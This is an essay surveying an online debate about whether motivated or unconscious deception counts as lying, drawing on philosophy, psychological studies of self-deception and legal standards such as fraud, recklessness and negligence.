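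In the comments on his reply, Davis accused Alexander of "motivatedly" playing dumb about an argument that Davis had explained at length elsewhere, and said he couldn't bring himself to continue. Alexander denied it, and cited the accusation as further evidence against a vocabulary that assumes we can detect each other's secret motives. They then had what Davis called a good conversation, and afterward he planned a post explaining his distinction more carefully.

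In the other case, a commenter told Taylor that she might have made a logical error because she was unconsciously motivated to help her side. She agreed that this was probably true. When the commenter asked whether she would also call it lying, she said that it was hyperbole, that some hyperbole is lying, and that she weakly thought hers was. Alexander had predicted in July that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar, and here she came close to calling herself one. But the commenter had asked politely and Taylor already used the word in her wider sense, and neither would be true of most people accused of lying.

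In Hoffman's July dialogue "Blatant lies are the best kind!", one character says it is a bad sign if someone gets angry instead of curious when you question his honour. Anger would be a useful clue only if deceivers got angry much more often than honest people, and Alexander expected nearly everyone to get angry at the word "liar". If 90 percent of deceivers and 80 percent of honest people would get angry, you learn almost nothing from an angry response. A mild question about the evidence would probably work better, since fewer honest people would take offence at it.

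### Why people want the stronger word

People have a practical reason to say "lie" when they mean something less than lying. Arnold observed that if you say "Carl lied!", either Carl's friends defend him or everyone else is outraged. If you say that Carl is making a motivated error, people shrug, because everybody makes those. But some motivated errors matter a lot, especially when Carl is influential or his listeners share his motive, so Arnold had wished for a more forceful word.

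He soon gave up on inventing a new term. A commenter called Bendini argued that new jargon starts out precise, spreads to people who need it translated, and ends up meaning whatever people most often want to say. Bendini thought a word that meant "this person's bias is important" would be powerful, so people would misuse it unless misusing it had consequences for them. Bendini preferred existing phrases, such as "Carl has a conflict of interest" or "Carl is quite attached to this belief".

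In his comment on alarm fatigue, Hoffman accepted that shouting that a particular person is lying makes sense when bad actors are rare. But when a pattern of motivated reasoning is everywhere, people get tired of alarms, and each one gives the false impression that everything else is normal. His example was the television in his childhood home, on which skilled advertisers encouraged him to eat unhealthy food. If you tell parents that television is bad for children, they feel vaguely guilty and carry on, because everybody knows that already. If you convince them that the advertisers are out to get them, they may become too afraid of one threat or suspicious of everything. He would have liked his parents and their friends to work out a shared way of describing the problem before acting on it.

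This is a strange position for an ally of Taylor's, because it counts against calling people liars. Taylor could answer that her post described a pattern and accused hardly anyone by name. But people use the word "scam" to warn others, and readers responded by asking who the supposed scammers were.

Hoffman didn't think avoiding harsh words would solve the problem either. *Can crimes be discussed literally?* gives examples of institutions that rely on false statements. American defendants who accept a plea bargain have to affirm under oath that nobody used threats or promises to get them to plead guilty, though the bargain consists of such promises. Hospital staff certify that they gave drugs and tests on a schedule that no nurse with so many patients could keep. If you call this lying, Hoffman wrote, people reply that everyone does it and that the system couldn't work otherwise. They hear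 an attack, even if you only wanted to know how far to trust hospital statistics.

The reader Jonathan Monroe objected that the plea-bargain oath deceives nobody, because the judge knows what is going on. Hoffman answered that the judge is one very well-informed person, and that the oath lets officials tell everyone else that the system forbids coerced confessions. Another reader suggested replacing "lie" with "inaccurate", but Hoffman pointed out that this doesn't distinguish statements meant to deceive from honest mistakes.

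These examples weaken Alexander's case for the narrow definition, because even an accurate use of "lie" in the narrow sense can start a fight and stop people from listening. They don't support a wide definition, though, since the nurse knows she is filling in the wrong time. A longer description would often avoid the bad reaction. You could say that nurses record the scheduled time instead of the actual time, which also gives a statistician more information than "lie" does. But long descriptions are tedious to repeat, and they make it easy for a hospital to treat the matter as a detail of its paperwork.

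### A court without punishments

In the exchange with Arnold that the *Partial summary* reproduces, Taylor's own answer was to discuss deception much as courts do, but without punishing anyone for it. Courts don't assume good faith, and it would be ridiculous if they did. She wanted to keep what she called the norms of a philosophy club, where members give reasons for their views, avoid insults and mostly assume good faith. But she thought these norms had a security flaw, because a club that assumes good faith can't discuss people who obscure the truth for money.

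But courts also assume they catch only a few offenders, so they punish severely, which makes everyone secretive and defensive. Taylor wanted a way to talk about deception without disproportionately punishing people who got caught up in it. An organisation might still get a reputation for giving in to social pressure, but she considered that a much milder consequence.

Arnold doubted that people could use legal terms like "fraud" without implying punishment. The first definition he found for "fraud" was "wrongful or criminal deception", and he associated the word with fines and prison. He also distinguished criticizing someone from accusing them of breaking a rule. Communities expel people who keep breaking rules, he argued, so the accused have to defend themselves, and accusers who exaggerate should lose credibility. Arnold believed that his own community enforced a rule against lying. He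 thought that letting people publicly debate whether Bob had lied, while insisting that this was no attack on Bob, would weaken both that rule and the community's ability to have rules at all. As he understood them, Taylor and Hoffman thought that the rules were largely an illusion that protected the powerful.

Arnold seems right about the vocabulary. Taylor could promise not to punish anyone herself, but she couldn't make that promise for her readers. A donor who reads that a charity is a fraud will probably stop giving, whatever the writer says about forgiveness. It is also unclear why anyone would confess. In the comments on Davis's reply, one person liked the idea of truth and reconciliation but regretted that neither was likely without the threat of punishment.

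Arnold suggested holding difficult conversations in private at first and normally publishing them later. Each participant could veto publication, but the others could ignore a veto used to hide wrongdoing. He admitted that he wanted fewer public accusations partly because tense arguments ruined his sleep, a selfish reason that he said should perhaps make him suspicious of the rest of his case.

They also told each other what would change their minds. Arnold said he would reconsider if he saw a public forum that used Taylor's norms, kept admitting new members and still worked well. Taylor listed several discoveries that would change her approach, though she thought them all unlikely. They included finding that the language of courts would make people hide so much more that it wasn't worth using, or that public criticism would permanently stop people with money from listening. Both concern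 the effects of using certain words. Taylor had wanted to keep appeals to consequences out of individual arguments, but she accepted that consequences could count against her own vocabulary.

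## Can someone lie without knowing it?

Taylor agreed that a lie has to be intentional, but she argued that the intention can be subconscious, so people can lie on purpose without noticing. If she is right, the car seller who blames the grinding on cold weather may be lying after all, because he is subconsciously trying to sell a bad car.

### Intent without awareness

Taylor said her view was essentially Hoffman's in his 2017 post *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*. Hoffman was answering Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had written that in small, high-trust communities almost everyone is almost always trying to do good, and that casting doubt on this is nearly always a bad idea.

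Hoffman's main example is a company that tests many versions of an advertisement and keeps whichever attracts the most customers, without asking why it works. Nobody at the company has to decide to mislead anyone, but the procedure doesn't favour true statements and most possible claims are false, so the company ends up making false claims. Hoffman had accused effective altruist organisations of misleading the public, and a common response was, in effect, that the organisations had never held a secret meeting to plan lies. He thought this was irrelevant because anyone can check whether an organisation's public statements are distorted.

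Someone on LessWrong asked what a non-conscious intent could be. One answer was that a brain can steer towards an outcome without representing it as a goal, which Davis later called "algorithmic intent". One reader suggested a test for it, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute an intention to someone when doing so makes their behaviour much simpler to describe. If the seller notices every noise in cars he might buy and none in cars he is selling, "he is trying to get a good price" explains both habits.

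The test matters because some things mislead people without having a goal. In Davis's *Algorithms of Deception*, a character called Reporter gives a selective account of what he has seen, and a listener who relied on it loses her life's work. When she calls him a liar, he sincerely protests that everything he said was true. Davis compares him to an eight-line computer program, which also has no conscious intent. Taylor didn't think something without a goal could lie, so her answer would depend on whether a goal had shaped Reporter's selection.

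But Isenberg's traditional definition also requires a liar to disbelieve what he says, so an unconscious intention isn't enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If he believes it, he isn't lying, even if the enemy has none. The seller who blames the weather believes what he says. To count him as a liar, Taylor would have to show that the seller also unconsciously believes the gearbox is failing. Hoffman's example doesn't help, since the advertiser may have no belief about whether the advertisement is true.

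She could instead use the philosopher David Livingstone Smith's 2004 definition of lying as behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Under this definition, people can lie without being aware of it or believing that what they say is false, but silence can also count as lying, and so, presumably, can wearing a wig to hide baldness.

### What do most people mean by it?

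Alexander classed unintentional deception with complete honesty, as "not a lie", mainly because he thought most people already did. Taylor classed it with intentional deception, and Alexander said he still didn't understand why, except that she thought it was very bad. He agreed that it was, but said there was already a word for it, "bias", and that they belonged to a community devoted to overcoming bias.

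A reader had made a similar complaint to Hoffman two years earlier. The reader wanted to keep a term for deliberate deceivers, such as a partner who cheats and covers it up or a salesman who sells insurance he knows the customer doesn't need. He thought that stretching a word with strong connotations was a basic rhetorical trick, though he didn't think Hoffman had intended one.

Taylor denied that common usage settles the matter, and she doubted that Alexander had described it correctly. She linked to an article that she thought was inconsistent with his account. She also pointed out that he had complained of "strategic equivocation", which implies intent, though he couldn't know what the people doing it consciously intended. He replied that he only meant the equivocation served a strategic purpose, just as biologists can say that a short-lived animal has an evolutionary strategy without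 supposing that it planned one. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it he accepts that we can usefully describe behaviour as strategic when nobody consciously planned it, so he and Taylor differ mainly over whether to call that intent.

Experiments on how people use "lie" give Alexander some support. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked 68 people about Katerina, who hasn't studied for a test and tells her mother she is sick. Her mother takes her temperature, and to Katerina's surprise she really is sick. Seventy-four percent said she had lied, even though her statement was true. In 1990 Strichartz and Burton used puppet plays to compare children with adults. The youngest children judged by whether a statement was true, while the adults judged mainly by whether the speaker believed it, and less by whether the speaker meant to deceive. People who judge by belief probably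 won't call a sincere but biased forecast a lie.

But such results depend on the wording of the question. In a later experiment about a similar case, most people chose the answer "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie". The experimenters then asked these 266 people how they, or a researcher, would classify that answer, and 58 percent picked "Karen did lie".

Ordinary usage is also wider than the traditional definition because people call some true but misleading statements lies. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she says that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, she has misled John without lying. But when researchers showed 400 people fourteen cases in which a speaker implied something false, the participants judged ten of the cases to be lies. This counts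 against a definition that requires a false statement, but it doesn't help Taylor much, because these speakers knew that what they implied was false.

Even if Taylor's concept of lying is better than the ordinary one, people may struggle to use it. Malle and Nelson (2003) argued that when people must learn a legal concept of intention that differs slightly from their familiar one, the familiar one interferes and makes their decisions unreliable. Taylor's readers would face the same difficulty with "lie".

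### Four people running late

One commenter on Davis's reply tried to find where most people draw the line by comparing four false statements about being late. In the clearest case, an employee knowingly gives the boss a false excuse. In the other three, someone says "ten minutes" when it will take twenty.

| What is going on | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| The employee plans a false excuse | Lie | Lie |
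| The speaker doesn't think of it as lying, but would immediately say "twenty" if asked privately with nothing at stake | Lie, if an unnoticed belief and intention count | Lie |
| The speaker would still say "ten" in private, and would find the wishful thinking only by going back over the estimate | Not a lie | Lie |
| The speaker made a careful estimate that turned out wrong | Not a lie | Not a lie |

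The commenter thought most people would call it a lie to give the false excuse, or to say "ten minutes" when you would have said "twenty" in private. So although people define lying as conscious deception, in practice they also use the word when someone should very easily have noticed that a statement was wrong. The traditional definition can allow for this, because you can believe that a journey takes twenty minutes without thinking about it as you speak.

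To that extent Taylor is right that people can lie without noticing. But her dispute with Alexander was about the person who would have said "ten" even in private. The commenter thought Taylor meant to describe AI forecasters of this kind, and that most of them had made honest estimates. Even if wishful thinking affected a forecast, that doesn't mean the forecaster subconsciously intended to deceive anyone else. Someone who hates being late may underestimate how long a journey will take simply because the truth is unpleasant.

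### How often do people lie consciously?

Davis wondered whether the ordinary idea of lying rests on a mistake about psychology. He suggested that people who say convenient things they could recognise as false if pressed may usually have no conscious intention to deceive. He called this objection speculative and didn't try to prove it.

Davis borrowed the word "zaxlebax" from the philosopher Roderick Long, who invented it and defined it as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". The monument is a stone obelisk, so using the word as Long defined it implies something false. Davis suggested that "lying" might have the same defect, because its definition mentions conscious intent but its most common examples may be people who say convenient things without checking whether they are true.

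Davis conflated two kinds of people here. Some would admit the truth under pressure, like the latecomer who would have said "twenty" in private, and the narrow definition can count them as liars. Others never checked and may not know the truth. The definition would fail to fit its usual examples only if most of the people we call liars had never checked.

Hoffman had found such an example in Alexander's own writing. In a 2014 essay, Alexander discussed a Republican who said that his Democratic opponent had voted with Obama's economic policies 97 percent of the time. The figure was real, but it covered all votes, not just economic ones. Alexander called the claim a lie, though one based on slightly misinterpreting a real statistic. Davis asked how Alexander could know that it was deliberate. The politician or an aide might have misread the figure because it suited them, then not checked. Alexander's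 use of the word without establishing intent is some evidence for Taylor's claim about usage, but not strong evidence, because people call almost any falsehood in politics a lie, as the commenter with the lateness examples pointed out.

Alexander thought Davis was wrong about the psychology. He pointed out that many guilty criminals claim to be innocent, and that it matters greatly that they are lying. He added that "lie" would be worth keeping even if nobody ever lied. Atheists still use "God" for something they think doesn't exist, rather than reassigning the word to the most powerful person around. Many standard examples of "lie", such as the criminals' claims, fit its definition, unlike those of "zaxlebax", though this doesn't show that conscious lies are more common than unconscious ones.

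Research on deception supports Davis best on small social lies. *Easy Lies* (2023) discusses someone who tells a friend that her muffins are the "best ever". If this happens at a shared dinner, the guest starts hiding her disgust at the first bite, before anyone has asked her opinion. By the time she praises the muffin, she has no decision left to make and may not think of what she says as a lie. She still knows how it tasted, so she isn't deceiving herself.

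Self-deception may also make people better at deceiving others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that it evolved for this purpose, because people who believe their own story don't show the signs of conscious deception and are spared the mental effort of lying. If this is right, the seller's sincerity helps him sell the car, which is close to what Taylor had in mind.

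Psychologists were having much the same argument eight years before Taylor and Alexander. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, Vrij (2011) objected that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. He also disputed the claim that people are good at detecting lies. This weakens the theory that we fool ourselves to deceive others better, since we have less reason to do so if we would get away with lying anyway. In *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) listed "Are self-deceivers lying?" among ten major questions that their commentators had raised.

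Taylor's position is hardest to defend if self-deceivers have no hidden knowledge of the truth. When you deceive someone else, you normally disbelieve what you want them to believe. If self-deception worked the same way, the seller would have to believe both that the gearbox was fine and that it wasn't. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argued that this comparison makes self-deception needlessly puzzling. Wishful thinking could have led the seller to misjudge the noise, in which case he would not know, even unconsciously, that his claim was false.

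Philosophers haven't settled this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2023), they disagree about whether self-deception is intentional, whether self-deceivers recognise that their belief is unwarranted, whether they are morally responsible for it, and whether the tendency is adaptive or an accident of evolution. Isern Mas and Rodríguez Hannikainen, in *Self-Deception*, found that ordinary people treat intent, a change of belief and a motive as sufficient for self-deception, but not as necessary.

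A conscious lie can also become a sincere belief. In some experiments, people who lied about an event later rated it as more likely to have happened. A seller who lies to his first few buyers might half believe the story by the time he tells it to the tenth. So people can mislead others sincerely in several ways, but none of this research shows that they do so more often than they lie consciously, which Davis's argument requires.

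### Does a conscious liar deserve more blame?

Taylor also warned that excusing unconscious deception would lead to "rule by unconscious intent", in which the people best at hiding their motives from themselves could deceive everyone else without blame. A critic pointed out that a community could blame unconscious deception less than conscious deception without treating it as blameless. Taylor agreed that she had been imprecise, and limited the warning to communities that blame only conscious intent. *On Intentionality*, a later LessWrong post, similarly argues that if being unaware of a lie excuses it, people have a strong incentive to stay unaware.

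The critic gave four reasons for treating conscious deception more severely, and Taylor answered each of them:

- **Conscious liars can do more damage, because they can put more thought and resources into the lie.** Taylor accepted this.
- **Unconscious deceivers are easier to correct, for example by speaking to them privately.** Taylor thought this was generally false. Someone you talk out of one unconscious lie will almost always go on to tell others, because not lying to yourself is hard work. A conscious liar can stop whenever that is more convenient.
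- **Conscious liars are harder to detect.** Taylor thought this was generally false too. They often seem nervous or take longer to answer, while self-deceivers usually feel safe.
- **Unconscious deception is hard to distinguish from an innocent mistake.** Taylor replied that no justice process can reliably separate conscious from unconscious deception anyway, so people should ask what such a process *can* establish.

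Taylor's concession about damage is important because the seller can misinterpret a noise without noticing, but he can hardly forge a service record that way. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory supports her on detection, but if Vrij is right that people are poor at spotting lies, the signs she mentions won't help much in practice.

Taylor's answer about correction weakens an argument on her own side. Davis wanted to blame people for motivated reasoning partly because it responds to incentives, including blame, in a way simple mistakes don't. If Taylor is right that people who stop telling one unconscious lie nearly always carry on with others, blame won't deter them much. Blame might still protect listeners by making them trust the speaker less.

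### Should have known

Taylor thought the courts supported her view. She imagined someone who sells a chemical as a cure, has enough information to know that it won't work, and tells the judge that he wasn't conscious of this while he was selling it. She wrote that no serious court would accept that defence. Other commenters added the legal phrase "knew or should have known".

The law treats some unawareness as blameworthy, but it separates several states of mind that Taylor's wide sense of "lie" combines. In the comments on Hoffman's 2017 post, someone who had practised criminal law described the four used by the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Suppose the car's gearbox fails on the motorway and the buyer crashes. The seller acted purposely if he sold her the car because he wanted her to crash, and knowingly if he only wanted the money but was practically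 certain she would crash. He acted recklessly if he knew there was a serious risk and unreasonably ignored it, and negligently if he was unaware of a risk he should have recognised.

Hoffman replied that public standards of honesty should concern conduct, not inner states, because self-deception is so common. You would compare what someone did with what a reasonable person acting in good faith would have done. The lawyer said this was roughly how civil law works, but criminal law usually looks at the defendant's state of mind. The lawyer also doubted that any objective standard could separate well-intentioned people from the wilfully obtuse. Lawyers don't agree on what "intent" means. Crump, in *What Does Intent Mean?*, distinguishes definitions that require a purpose, definitions that require knowledge, and looser ones that require neither.

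Fraud usually requires more than carelessness. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company's directors had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company needed official consent for this, which it failed to get. The House of Lords found that the directors had not committed deceit because they had honestly believed their statement. A statement made recklessly, without caring whether it was true, would have counted as deceit. The next year Parliament made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. This liability was separate from deceit, so it covered honest but careless directors without classing them as deceivers.

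American law has similar intermediate categories. The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, treats "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth as equivalent to knowledge. That would fit the seller who turns up the radio and keeps putting off the inspection, if he does so to avoid finding out. Many states also let people sue for negligent misrepresentation if they suffer a loss by justifiably relying on a careless statement. New York's Martin Act goes further. One commenter said that it prohibits securities fraud without any intent requirement. This is nearly right, but prosecutors still have to prove intent for a felony.

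So the law supports Taylor's view that "I didn't realise" is often a poor excuse. But it mostly supports Alexander's view on the choice of words, because it tends to give carelessness its own name and a lighter penalty. The Martin Act is an exception, since it uses the word "fraud" even where nobody intended to deceive.

One commenter on Davis's reply proposed applying the same idea to public argument, by asking whether someone was "epistemically negligent" instead of whether he lied or rationalized. A person is epistemically negligent if he failed to check something he could and should have checked. The seller who heard grinding for months should have had the gearbox inspected before calling it fine, whatever he told himself about the weather. A forecaster raising money for an AI project might have to look up how earlier forecasts had turned out.

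Deciding what people ought to check is the difficult part. Courts have built up such standards over centuries, and the commenter thought a forum would find it hard to write its own. Another participant thought the forum was already doing so piecemeal, much as judges develop the common law. Soares moved in a similar direction in 2023, after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, when he advised communities to focus less on whether harmful people have bad intentions and more on patterns of harm.

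Another commenter objected that intent still matters when you decide what to do about someone. A community's leaders should treat a person who is biased but willing to learn differently from one who is working against them. If you tell a negligent seller that the noise sounds like a failing gearbox, he may have it inspected, but a dishonest one already knows and will probably look for a less observant buyer.
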